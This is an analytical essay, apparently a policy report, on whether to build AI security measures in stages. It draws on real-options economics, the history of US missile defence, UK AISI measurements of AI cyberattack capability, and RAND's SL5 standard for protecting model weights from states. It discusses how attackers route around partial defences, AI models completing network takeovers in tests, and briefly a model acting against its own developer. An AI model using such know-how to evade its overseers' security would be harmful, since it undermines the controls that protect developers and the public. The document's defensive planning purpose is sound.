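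This may not help the builder of an isolated network. The proof by Chronopoulos and colleagues requires the cost to rise faster than the size of the project, as it can at a wind farm, and that condition already favors splitting a project. When a measure has high fixed costs, its cost rises more slowly than its size. Chronopoulos and colleagues expect their result to hold in that case too, but they leave the proof to later work. *Stepwise Investment Value under Stage Specific Uncertainty* gives each stage its own uncertainty and finds that greater uncertainty does not necessarily count against building in steps.

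The case for one large investment also rests on assumptions that may not hold for a safety measure. The most important is that a firm that has built nothing earns nothing while it waits, but is in no worse a position when the market improves later. In the example with a 20 percent premium, the firm that builds everything at once waits until the market is about a sixth larger than when it would have built the first part. Without fluctuations, that growth takes roughly ten years at the model's growth rate. A developer who copied this policy would have no protection while the threat grew by the same proportion.

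The threat may also grow too fast for the formula, which works only if the market grows more slowly than the discount rate. Otherwise the firm would gain by waiting forever. A threat that doubles every year grows far faster than this limit. Below the limit, faster growth favours the single investment, because the firm does not have to wait long for the market to justify the whole project. The same may be true for AI, since a developer who is confident that the complete measure will be necessary within a year or two has little time to use a separate first stage or learn from it.

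The firm in the model also learns nothing by building. Kort and colleagues note that research on R&D projects gives a different reason for working in stages: completing one step produces information about whether to take the next. This reason applies to any safety measure whose cost or workability is unknown. An isolated network that staff cannot use productively is a bad purchase at any level of threat, and building a small version first can reveal this for a fraction of the price.

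### Sunk money and irreversible harm

Arrow and Fisher's argument and the theory of investment use much the same mathematics, but they can lead a safety planner to opposite conclusions because they treat different acts as irreversible. In the investment models the irreversible act is spending money, while in Arrow and Fisher's model it is destroying the wilderness. A decision about an AI safety measure can involve both kinds of irreversibility.

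The two can be compared by asking what each mistake costs. If the builder pays 100 for the complete system and the threat proves mild, 70 of that was unnecessary, because a first stage for 30 would have been enough. If the builder stages and the threat proves serious, the builder pays the premium of 20 and suffers some additional loss r while protection is partial. The quantity r is the loss in the serious case only, so R is p times r if a mild threat causes no loss. Building at once is better when

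p(20 + r) > 70(1 - p).

The next table shows how likely a serious threat must be for this condition to hold. The dollar figures are for a complete system that costs $10 billion. Each chance is the probability at which a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage would produce the same expected loss.

| Loss r | In dollars | Equivalent chance of catastrophe during the partial stage | Build at once if p is above |
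|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | $1 billion | 0.1 percent | 0.70 |
| 50 | $5 billion | 0.5 percent | 0.50 |
| 200 | $20 billion | 2 percent | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | $100 billion | 10 percent | 0.06 |

The sunk cost can't exceed 70, but the possible harm has no upper limit, so even a modest chance of a serious threat can justify building the complete system at once when partial protection leaves a large gap. If the first stage already prevents most of the harm, however, r is small, and the argument for learning first is as strong as it would be for a factory, even for a grave threat. Paying for the complete system now reduces r only if it would be available sooner than the second stage.

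*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* emphasises that each kind of irreversibility is also a matter of degree. An owner can use a guarded building for other work, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, although copies of it remain in use. The post also points out that delay helps only if the decision-maker will know more later or the action will become more worthwhile, and that some opportunities disappear during the wait.

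Economists disagree about how generally the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it does so in more cases than most economists had recognised. But this does not hold if people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Working through the costs of a particular measure is safer than treating "keep options open" as a rule.

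Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, applies the argument for waiting to AI laws. He argues that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise, and that new rules for every innovation risk getting governance wrong. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He replies to critics who say the risks are too great to wait that speculative risks call for federal rules rather than rushed state laws, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

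Rinehart's argument is strongest for harms that appear gradually and that courts or regulators can correct, such as discrimination by an automated hiring tool. In those cases, waiting produces evidence while the harm remains tolerable. The case for delay is weaker because a law is easier to undo than a building, although firms can't recover what they have spent on compliance. A legislature can keep much of the flexibility that Rinehart values by passing a law with an expiry date.

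Critics can answer that, for a catastrophe, the decisive information may arrive together with the harm. Waiting has option value only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Detection can provide such a warning when smaller incidents come before larger ones and the remaining work can be finished within the warning period. If a secure facility takes four years to build and evidence of a serious threat comes one year ahead, a builder who waits for that evidence will finish three years too late, even with perfect detection. Detection can still justify a staged approach in that case, but the first stage has to include the slow parts of the facility as well as the monitoring.

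### A later decision must be a real one

The saving in the worked example depends on the builder being willing to stop after the first stage. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued that a sequence of decisions is an option only if its holder can tell when to abandon it. They argued that this is difficult when a firm's own efforts can change the outcome. A team whose project has not yet succeeded can propose another attempt or a different goal, so the evidence never clearly shows that the project has failed.

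Evidence about safety measures is often even less clear. If no attack comes after the first stage, one manager may conclude that the threat was mild, another that the first stage worked, and a third that the attack is still to come. The team that built the first stage also depends on the second for its budget and for work that uses its skills.

Suppose the threat is equally likely to be mild or serious, and the builder still goes ahead with the second stage half the time when it is mild. The builder then pays for the second stage three times out of four. This raises the expected cost of staging from 75 to 97.5, before any loss from partial protection, and removes nearly all of the saving. A builder who always continues pays 120 and would have done better to buy the complete system at the start.

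Setting a date for the decision helps. Anthropic, for example, gave itself two weeks after its first isolation study to settle the next steps. But a date alone does not prevent the problem that Adner and Levinthal describe. The builder also needs to write down, before the first stage begins, which findings would end the project. The opposite failure occurs when the threat proves serious and the second stage never gets built, which raises the expected loss but not the construction cost.

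## Whether part of a measure protects, and how attackers respond

In the worked example of the last section, the case for building in stages depended on R, the expected loss while protection is partial. R depends on how the parts of the measure fit together. If an attacker has to defeat every part in turn, the first part helps as soon as it works. If the parts block different ways in, an attacker can avoid the finished ones and use a way that is still open.

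### Layers and alternative routes

Suppose a thief who wants a model's weights has to get into a guarded building, then onto a restricted network, and then past a system that requires more than one person to copy the weights. Each layer lets through 20 percent of attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.8 percent of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all three. The first layer stops 80 percent of attempts, the second another 16 percent, and the third another 3.2 percent. A builder who adds one layer at a time therefore gets most of the protection from the first stage.

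Now suppose there are ten ways to steal the weights, such as hacking in from outside or bribing an employee, and any one of them is enough. Closing nine stops nine in ten thieves who choose at random, but it doesn't stop a thief who knows which way is still open, so the first nine stages give no protection against informed attackers until the tenth is finished. The land inside a dike ring likewise floods if any one segment fails, which is why in the Dutch models all the segments are usually raised together.

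Whether staging makes sense can depend on the structure of the measure. In the earlier example, the complete system costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Assume that, if the threat is serious, there is a 10 percent chance that a thief makes one attempt while only the first stage is in place, and that any successful theft leads to the catastrophe. If the first stage is one of three layers, the share of attempts that succeed is 19.2 percentage points higher than with the complete system. The extra expected loss is then $19 billion, and building everything at once is better if the chance of a serious threat is above 25 percent. If the first stage instead closes nine of ten routes and the thief knows which one is still open, the extra expected loss is about $99 billion, and building at once is better if that chance is above about 6 percent.

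Staging by coverage can easily leave a route open for attackers. If a developer keeps one copy of a model in a secure pilot site and another in an ordinary data centre, a thief will take the one in the data centre. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would protect a model from theft only if every copy stayed inside them.

The figures for layers assume that the thief tries once. A thief who can try ten times without alerting anyone gets past one layer 89 percent of the time, two layers 34 percent of the time and all three 8 percent of the time. In that case the first layer adds little protection and the second adds the most. How useful a first stage is on its own may therefore depend on whether it detects failed attempts and lets the defender respond.

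Layers can also fail together. Suppose that one attempt in ten has the help of a senior administrator who can defeat all three. Each layer, tested alone, may still let through 20 percent of attempts, but the three together let through about 10 percent instead of the 0.8 percent expected if they failed independently. The first layer stops as many attempts as before, but the second and third together stop only about half as many as the builder expected, because many of the attempts that pass the first layer pass the others for the same reason. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same attacks, so a second stage is worth more if it works differently from the first.

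Where attackers have alternative routes, a partial measure can still help by raising the cost of an attack. In a hypothetical case, the cheapest route costs an attacker $1 million, the next $10 million and the last $100 million. A hundred groups can afford the first route, twenty the second and three the third. Closing the cheapest route stops the eighty groups that can't afford the next one, but the other twenty can still attack. Closing the $10 million route first stops nobody, because everyone who can afford it can also afford the cheapest. The builder should therefore close the routes in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. RAND's security levels follow a similar logic, with each level meant to hold off a more capable class of attacker.

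### When the attacker adapts

An attacker, unlike a river, can respond to what the builder does, and one response is to give up. An attacker who pays $1 million for an attempt and expects to gain $3 million from success will attack an unprotected target. After the first of the three layers cuts the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected gain is only $600,000, which is less than the attempt costs. The layer would stop four in five of this attacker's attempts, but it prevents all of them because the attacker no longer has a reason to try. It doesn't deter a state that values the weights at $1 billion, because even a 20 percent chance of getting them is worth $200 million.

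Attackers can also study the defence and find a way around it. Suppose they need a year to work around each new stage. The defence then works half the time if the builder deploys a stage every two years, but the builder stays ahead by deploying one every year. Automated tools for finding weaknesses may shorten the time attackers need.

A complete system also ages in this way, and its builder may have no next stage planned. But staging has a further drawback that R, as calculated so far, doesn't include. The first stage gives attackers a working version to practise on before the second arrives. If the second stage is just a larger version of the same design, attackers will already know part of how to defeat it.

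Keeping a defence secret delays attackers' learning, but a defence they don't know about can't deter them. A builder can try to get some of both benefits by announcing that a defence exists but hiding how it works. Staging by readiness also gives attackers nothing to probe, although the builder then learns nothing from real attacks.

### Nitze's criterion

In a speech in February 1985, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, proposed two conditions for defences against an adapting opponent. The United States was then considering weapons in space that could shoot down Soviet missiles. First, the defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, because otherwise it would be a tempting first target. Second, it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence must cost less than the opponent would pay to overcome the addition. If the defence costs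 more, the opponent can cancel each new stage at a lower price, and the defender gains nothing from continuing.

The second condition concerns the next addition, so a builder has to apply it again at every stage. A first stage may meet the condition against an opponent with few missiles, while a tenth stage fails it against one with hundreds. The condition also matters less when the defender is far richer. If defence costs ten times as much as attack, a country with a hundred times its opponent's resources can still afford to win.

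Both conditions apply to AI security. Monitoring software that runs on the same network as the models it protects may fail the first condition, because an intruder can begin by switching it off.

### The Safeguard site

The United States has been building missile defences against a changing threat for longer than anyone has been building AI safeguards. Safeguard, its first system to protect the country against intercontinental missiles, was planned in stages. In 1969 President Nixon proposed to start with sites that would protect American missile silos and to review each year whether the threat justified more. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited each country to two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one.

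The Army finished only one site, in North Dakota, which became fully operational on 1 October 1975 with 100 interceptors. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and the Army shut most of it down early in 1976. The programme had cost about $6 billion.

Safeguard failed both of the conditions Nitze later set. By 1975 the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each missile, so a small part of its arsenal could exhaust Safeguard's 100 interceptors. The site also depended on a few large radars, and without them it could not have tracked incoming warheads. The yearly reviews and the treaty saved the cost of the other sites, about a dozen in the full plan. One radar stayed in service to give early warning of an attack, so part of the first stage remained useful after the project ended.

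### Fielding interceptors before testing them

A second attempt began in 2002, when a presidential directive ordered the Pentagon to start deploying ground-based interceptors in 2004. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed the effort ever since. It reported that by 2005 the Pentagon had spent $85 billion on missile defence over twenty years and expected to spend another $66.5 billion by 2011. The Pentagon was fielding the system in "blocks", starting with the most mature parts and leaving others, such as a laser carried by an aircraft, for later.

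This was nominally staged, but the work on successive stages overlapped. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, published in 2006, found that the Missile Defense Agency was developing the interceptors' technology, completing their design and fielding them at the same time, before any end-to-end test of the system. Cost, quantity and performance all suffered. The agency was more cautious with the parts it was not yet fielding, and tried to prove their technology before committing to more development. The Pentagon cancelled two of these, the aircraft laser and a faster interceptor, before they went into production.

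The first interceptors needed "extensive and expensive" retrofits, according to SpaceNews. An upgraded version fared worse. It failed both of its flight tests, and the agency had already delivered 12 of them when it stopped deliveries in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The cost of the flight testing needed to confirm the design worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, and ten of the delivered interceptors needed another retrofit.

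Shared faults of this kind also reduce the benefit of firing more than one interceptor at each target, which the agency tried in a test described in GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020). If each interceptor hits half the time and the misses are independent, firing two raises the chance of a hit to 75 percent, but if every miss comes from the same design fault, the chance stays at 50 percent.

Government offices have disagreed about how much protection the interceptors give. In January 2016 the Pentagon's testing office judged that they could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. In February GAO concluded that the flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*. Nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the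 interceptors have never been tested in a real attack. They may have helped deter one, or the threat of American retaliation may have been the only deterrent.

The agency has continued to overlap its stages. In August 2019 it cancelled a redesigned kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that hits the warhead. According to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024), it then planned to start producing the next interceptor before finishing the design, to speed up flight testing. GAO found that the agency carried out less than half of its planned tests in the 2022 fiscal year. After two decades it had fielded just over 40 interceptors, which were still meant to stop only a limited attack (GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) gives North Korea and Iran as examples of attackers).

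GAO mainly criticises this overlap, rather than the fielding of a defence in parts. The Missile Defense Agency often paid for the second stage before it knew whether the first worked, and so gave up much of what staging can save. The agency had reason to hurry because North Korea's missiles were improving, and an AI developer under similar pressure could easily make the same choice.

### Golden Dome

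President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a more complete system that would defend the whole country against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by China and Russia. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, now has two stages. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, first described them publicly in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Pentagon intends to connect and upgrade existing systems by 2028 to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a smaller state, and to add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

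The programme has tried to deter attackers without giving them useful information. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein announced the first stage's purpose, but that a spokesperson declined to give details, citing operational security.

The official cost estimates are far apart because they describe different systems. Guetlein puts the programme at $185 billion over ten years, up from an original $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system that meets the executive order's requirements would cost $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years. CBO priced its own hypothetical design because the Pentagon had not released one. On 19 August, a CBO official said that Guetlein's office had refused every request for a briefing, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon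 rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). CBO thought that the Pentagon was planning a more limited system or expected other budgets to pay for part of it. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) gives interceptor purchases as an example of what other budgets might cover.

CBO's design shows how hard Nitze's second condition is to meet. About 60 percent of the total cost goes to a layer of 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. That is roughly $70 billion per target, far more than a missile costs. An attacker could exceed the layer's capacity by launching eleven missiles at once. The other layers might stop the extra missile, but the attacker could keep adding more.

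So many interceptors are needed because satellites keep moving, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. This also limits what a partial deployment could do. If capacity is proportional to numbers, it takes about 780 interceptors to keep one target always within reach. Any fewer would leave gaps, much like leaving one of the ten routes open, and an attacker who tracked the satellites could wait for a gap.

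Guetlein conceded part of the cost problem in April, when he told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats cannot work for long. The second stage includes cheaper technology for this reason. That month he also described current threats as "designed to evade or overwhelm our existing defenses", so he too expects opponents to adapt.

The contest to develop the orbiting interceptors is more cautious than the earlier programme. It has four milestones, with $3.2 billion in prizes for companies that pass them. The Pentagon plans to decide on large-scale production afterwards. Guetlein has said that these interceptors may prove unaffordable. He announced in August 2026 that twelve contractors had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests. But sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had since dropped SpaceX and two others from the work on control software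 because of weak first-stage results, and that two more companies were out of another part of the contest. The Russian newspaper Kommersant summarised Bloomberg's report on 1 December in *Bloomberg* (2026). If the report is right, the Pentagon is using first-stage results to rule out some options before it decides on large-scale production.

At a Senate hearing on 29 September, witnesses discussed protecting some places before others. MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports that CBO's David Mosher told senators a smaller system, or one built in phases, would cost less. Because of the staging premium, building in phases saves money only if the builder stops early or pays for some of the system much later.

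A later stage also needs money from a later Congress. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 fiscal year, about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* favours no funding, because a weapon is easier to stop before anyone builds it. It cites an estimate that the country has spent around $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades "with little to show for it".

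The missile record probably overstates the defender's difficulty in one respect. Each interceptor can be used only once, against one target, while a developer who fixes a software flaw can copy the fix to every machine at almost no cost. Guards, shielding and staff vetting can't be copied this way. The record understates the difficulty in another respect, because a missile can be traced to whoever launched it, who then risks retaliation, while a thief who copies model weights may never be identified and can often try again.

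### How fast AI attackers are improving

Missile threats change over years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how fast AI systems are improving at cyberattacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends, and AISI said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber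 capability advancing?* that it could not yet tell whether a faster trend had begun.

These estimates rest on little data at the upper end. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. Leaving out any single earlier model changes the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on one unusual result. Data from METR, a research organisation that measures a broader range of software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

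AISI has also tested whether models can carry out a whole attack. In one test, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had beaten before. Both networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do against a well-defended developer.

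OpenAI's ratings of how much its models could help an attacker are a later sign of the pace. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, the company treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical" (*Path to Astra*). We can't infer a growth rate from this, because OpenAI makes these judgements itself and the first one was precautionary. But a developer that had started a two-year plan in February to prepare its defences for the Critical level would have been less than a third of the way through.

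### The useful life of a stage

These doubling times give a rough estimate of how long a stage stays useful. Suppose attackers can only just break the existing defence, and a new stage multiplies the ability they need by F. If their ability doubles every D months, they catch up after D × log₂F months. The same calculation gives the interval between dike heightenings. The time spent building the stage must be subtracted from this period, because attackers keep improving during construction.

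| Increase in the ability an attacker needs | Lead time | Useful life if ability doubles every 8 months | Useful life if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 months | 24 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 24 months | 3 months | none: out of date 8 months before it opens |
| 100-fold | 24 months | 29 months | 7 months |
| 1,000-fold | 24 months | 56 months | 23 months |

At the faster pace, a tenfold improvement is useful only if it arrives quickly. A stage that takes two years has to raise the required ability more than 34-fold to be useful when it opens. Small stages therefore suit measures that a developer can change in weeks or months, while slow measures need large stages, which makes them more like complete systems. A developer who planned a two-year, 100-fold stage in November 2025 would have expected it to last more than two years after opening. By February,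 after the revision from 8 months to 4.7, the same developer would have expected it to last only seven months.

The table probably exaggerates how quickly protection wears out. Task length is an imperfect measure of an attacker's ability, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Many attackers also lack access to the newest models. If they are always a year behind, each stage lasts a year longer against them, although they improve at the same rate. A state that had stolen a leading model, or a model acting against its own developer, would have no such delay.

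The calculation also applies only to defences that work by making an attack more laborious. Software improvements are defences of this kind, and a model that works faster and longer than a human expert reduces the labour needed to overcome them. A network with no outside connection is different, because better hacking does not by itself create a way in. Attackers could still try to get in through people, suppliers or physical access, but those routes may become easier more slowly. An isolated network, which takes longest to build, may therefore also be the protection that AI progress weakens least.

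## Long lead times: securing model weights against states

Protecting an AI model from theft by a powerful state takes years of preparation, because it depends on buildings, chips and staff as well as software. A developer therefore has to decide on this protection well before it knows whether or when a state will try to steal the model.

### Model weights and RAND's five levels

Developers produce a model's weights by training it on huge amounts of data. For the leading closed models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A thief gets the weights without that expense. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 Task Force, points out that the thief can also remove the safety training the developer added.

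RAND introduced its security levels in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 should hold against organised criminals and dishonest employees, and level 5 (SL5) against a state that has made the theft a top priority. Levels 2 and 4 cover attackers in between.

Developers can reach the lower levels in small stages. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, which a developer can introduce gradually over six to 12 months. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might be starting on level 4. Her estimate is consistent with the reviews that, according to the *Financial Times*, put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below level 3.

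According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study in which Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, said it had learned of a theft of intellectual property from the AI data centre of a top US company, which it did not name.

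### What a developer cannot add late

The draft SL5 standard assumes an attack by the equivalent of about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use access their state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its own research, whose work other states might also want to sabotage.

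The draft takes its building rules from those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and shielding must keep radio signals from leaking out. Builders should include the shielding in the original construction as far as possible. Edouard Harris, an author of the Gladstone study, told TIME that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" that nobody can retrofit to the necessary level. The study also found that many critical parts have waiting times of several years, and that many come mostly or only from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, recommends that the Department of Commerce map these supply chains and discourage purchases from China.

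The network must have no connection to the outside. The weights stay in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data slows down a thief who has defeated every other defense. For illustration, copying one terabyte of weights at 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years. But the limit also applies to the developer, who would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that is now building several sites for joint training may therefore be making SL5 harder to reach.

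The AI chips need to keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, so that someone who controls the surrounding computer or taps the cables learns nothing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this, and makers of commercial chips do not design them to resist physical attack. New hardware features take years, and an AI developer can influence them only while the chip maker is still planning. The draft suggests that the developer could avoid this wait by limiting the chips to a small set of operations and verifying that no combination of them leaks the weights, though this would make the software more complicated.

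Vetting staff is the other slow part. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be there at all times. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many people who are not US citizens. The draft therefore proposes private vetting, but leaves open whether this can detect people recruited by a state. Stronger vetting might require government help or even a new law.

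One part of SL5, screening incoming data for hidden attacks, has no known solution. Outside data may contain attacks on the models that learn from it or read it, and no existing method reliably detects those made by a sophisticated opponent. A developer can build a separate area for screening without knowing whether the screening will ever work well enough, so even one that began all the slow parts today could not be sure of reaching SL5.

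### Ready within six months

The SL5 Task Force plans to stage the work by readiness, so developers would not have to work under these conditions now. The target is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could activate SL5 within about six months of deciding to. Until activation, researchers could keep using ordinary networks while the company constructs buildings, negotiates with chip makers and vets its staff.

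The draft deals only with the slow parts, and Thiergart and colleagues note that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. RAND allows six to 12 months for level 3 alone, so a developer that had finished its shielded halls but neglected ordinary security would probably miss the six-month target. Developers therefore have to keep improving their existing systems during the years of construction, both to stay protected and to make fast activation possible.

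Preparation could be wasted even if the threat stays serious. A developer that activates SL5 and finds that its researchers can't work productively may switch back, so it should try out the working conditions before it pays for the buildings.

### Why a long lead time can favour an early start

Uncertainty is often a good reason to delay a measure that a builder can put in place quickly. This changes when construction is slow. Bar-Ilan and colleagues studied an electric utility that loses $100 a year on every kilowatt of idle capacity and $250 on every kilowatt it is short. If the utility could build a plant overnight, it could end any shortage at once and would only need to worry about building too much. More uncertainty makes overbuilding more likely, so the utility would wait. If a plant takes years to build, demand can outgrow capacity without any quick remedy, which is a reason to start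 sooner.

In the utility's case, the two effects nearly cancel. Raising the typical yearly swing in demand from 10 to 450 megawatts delays a plant that takes one year to build by about a year, and brings forward one that takes eight years by only a few weeks. At a discount rate of zero, uncertainty makes no difference to the plan once construction takes longer than about ten months. A long lead time therefore mainly removes a reason to delay. The penalty for shortages matters more, since doubling it makes the utility start an eight-year plant about ten months earlier.

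A utility that runs short can buy electricity from its neighbours, but a developer can't buy back stolen weights. The push towards an early start should therefore be stronger in security. Suppose that a state will at some point begin a serious attempt, and that the developer will get no warning. Let A be the cost of each year by which the developer finishes its protection too early, and B the expected loss for each year by which it finishes too late. Putting off completion by a day saves a day's share of A if the attempt has not begun, and costs a day's share of B if it has. These balance on the date when

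chance that the attempt has begun = A / (A + B).

If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, the developer should aim for the date when this chance reaches 10 percent. If the attempt is equally likely to begin at any time between three and five years from now, that date is 3.2 years away. If the range is one to seven years, the average is still four years, but the best date is only 1.6 years away. A developer whose protection takes three years to build can wait about ten weeks before starting in the first case. In the second case, it should have started 17 months ago and should now start today.

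The result depends on B being larger than A. If finishing early were the worse mistake, more uncertainty would favour a later date. The result also assumes that the developer knows what to build. If it is unsure which design will work, it has a reason to experiment first, even though uncertainty about when an attack will come is a reason to start early. Governments have long used shielded rooms, so a developer can order them with some confidence. Committing a large sum to screening incoming data would be risky before researchers know how to do it.

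The cost of earliness, A, also depends on how the developer stages the work. Suppose that working under SL5 costs a developer $2 billion a year in lost research, and that the threat becomes serious three years after the slow parts are ready. If the developer keeps those parts in reserve until then and takes six months to activate SL5, it avoids $7 billion in lost research compared with working under SL5 from the start. Waiting is cheaper unless those six months add more than $7 billion in expected losses. For a catastrophe that did $1 trillion of damage, they would have to raise its probability by more than 0.7 percentage points. The figures are invented, but they show why readiness is attractive. It lets a developer build early without yet bearing the often larger cost of working in isolation.

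### How Anthropic revised its plans

Anthropic's public goals show a developer making this choice under time pressure. In February 2026 the company promised to begin one to three ambitious security projects by April. One candidate was a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections and matching physical security. Others included a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, and a system that would let researchers use models without handling the weights. Anthropic wanted to answer each chosen project's main questions within six months.

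On 2 April it announced that it had chosen two projects. One was the isolated environment, with the first study due by 15 May. The other was a method of signing a model's outputs to prove that they came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an intruder had altered the model. It did not choose the vetting trial, which resembles one of the slow parts of SL5.

On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the isolation deadline to 30 September. It said it expected to gain more safety from hardening its existing systems, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". It still intended to finish the study to reach a firmer view.

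The first reason supports building in stages, because each item on the hardening list starts protecting the weights as soon as it is completed. Anthropic justifies the list by comparing security to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The second reason is harder to judge. States will probably still want to steal leading models in 2029, so the long lead time is an argument for starting the network sooner. But a network that took three years would be useless if the danger of theft were greatest in the next two years and then passed. The postponement lasted only four and a half months.

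In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly met its goals. Besides building the prototype, it had looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had given other work priority over the physical security that would go with such a network. Its plan to run finished models in isolation soon is consistent with the doubts it had in May, because running a finished model requires far fewer outside connections than research does. The signing project also produced a working prototype, and the company now signs all internal traffic that carries model outputs. So far this has caught one rare and harmless fault.

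Anthropic has therefore tested the working conditions of an isolated network before building the shielded rooms. This order is sensible if the main doubt is whether staff can work under those conditions, but it leaves some of the slowest parts until last. In October the company did add the physical security of data centres to its hardening list, because it is building more data centres of its own.

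Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for most of the hardening list is 1 July 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time such automation arrives, but if both dates hold, its models will become much more valuable to a thief several months before the hardening is complete. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own account because the public roadmap leaves out details that could help attackers.

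### Full protection for finished models

Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could still run models for users under SL5. A year later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) answered that it could, within strict limits. The report proposes purpose-built facilities that only run trained models. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would check the most critical components by mathematical proof.

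In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe how they planned a data centre of this type. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps needed to run the centre, and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking and few people on site, and its users must accept delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". That conclusion counts directly against a strategy of hardening existing networks, but it is a lesson from one design exercise, and their slides give no measurements.

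Each centre would be a complete system for a narrow purpose. For a developer or government with many models, it could also be a first stage, fully protecting a few models and leaving decisions about the rest for later. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from IFP, another US think tank, proposes a similarly limited start, with federally funded research centres drafting guidelines for protecting weights and testing them in a government facility.

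Models would still have to be trained outside RAND's centres, where a thief could copy the weights before the developer moved them. The centres' fixed software would also be of little use to researchers who change their code every day, so RAND's design does not cover the case that most concerns the SL5 Task Force, a developer that is automating its own research. The draft SL5 standard addresses this case by letting AI systems run unreviewed experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves but still within the isolated network.

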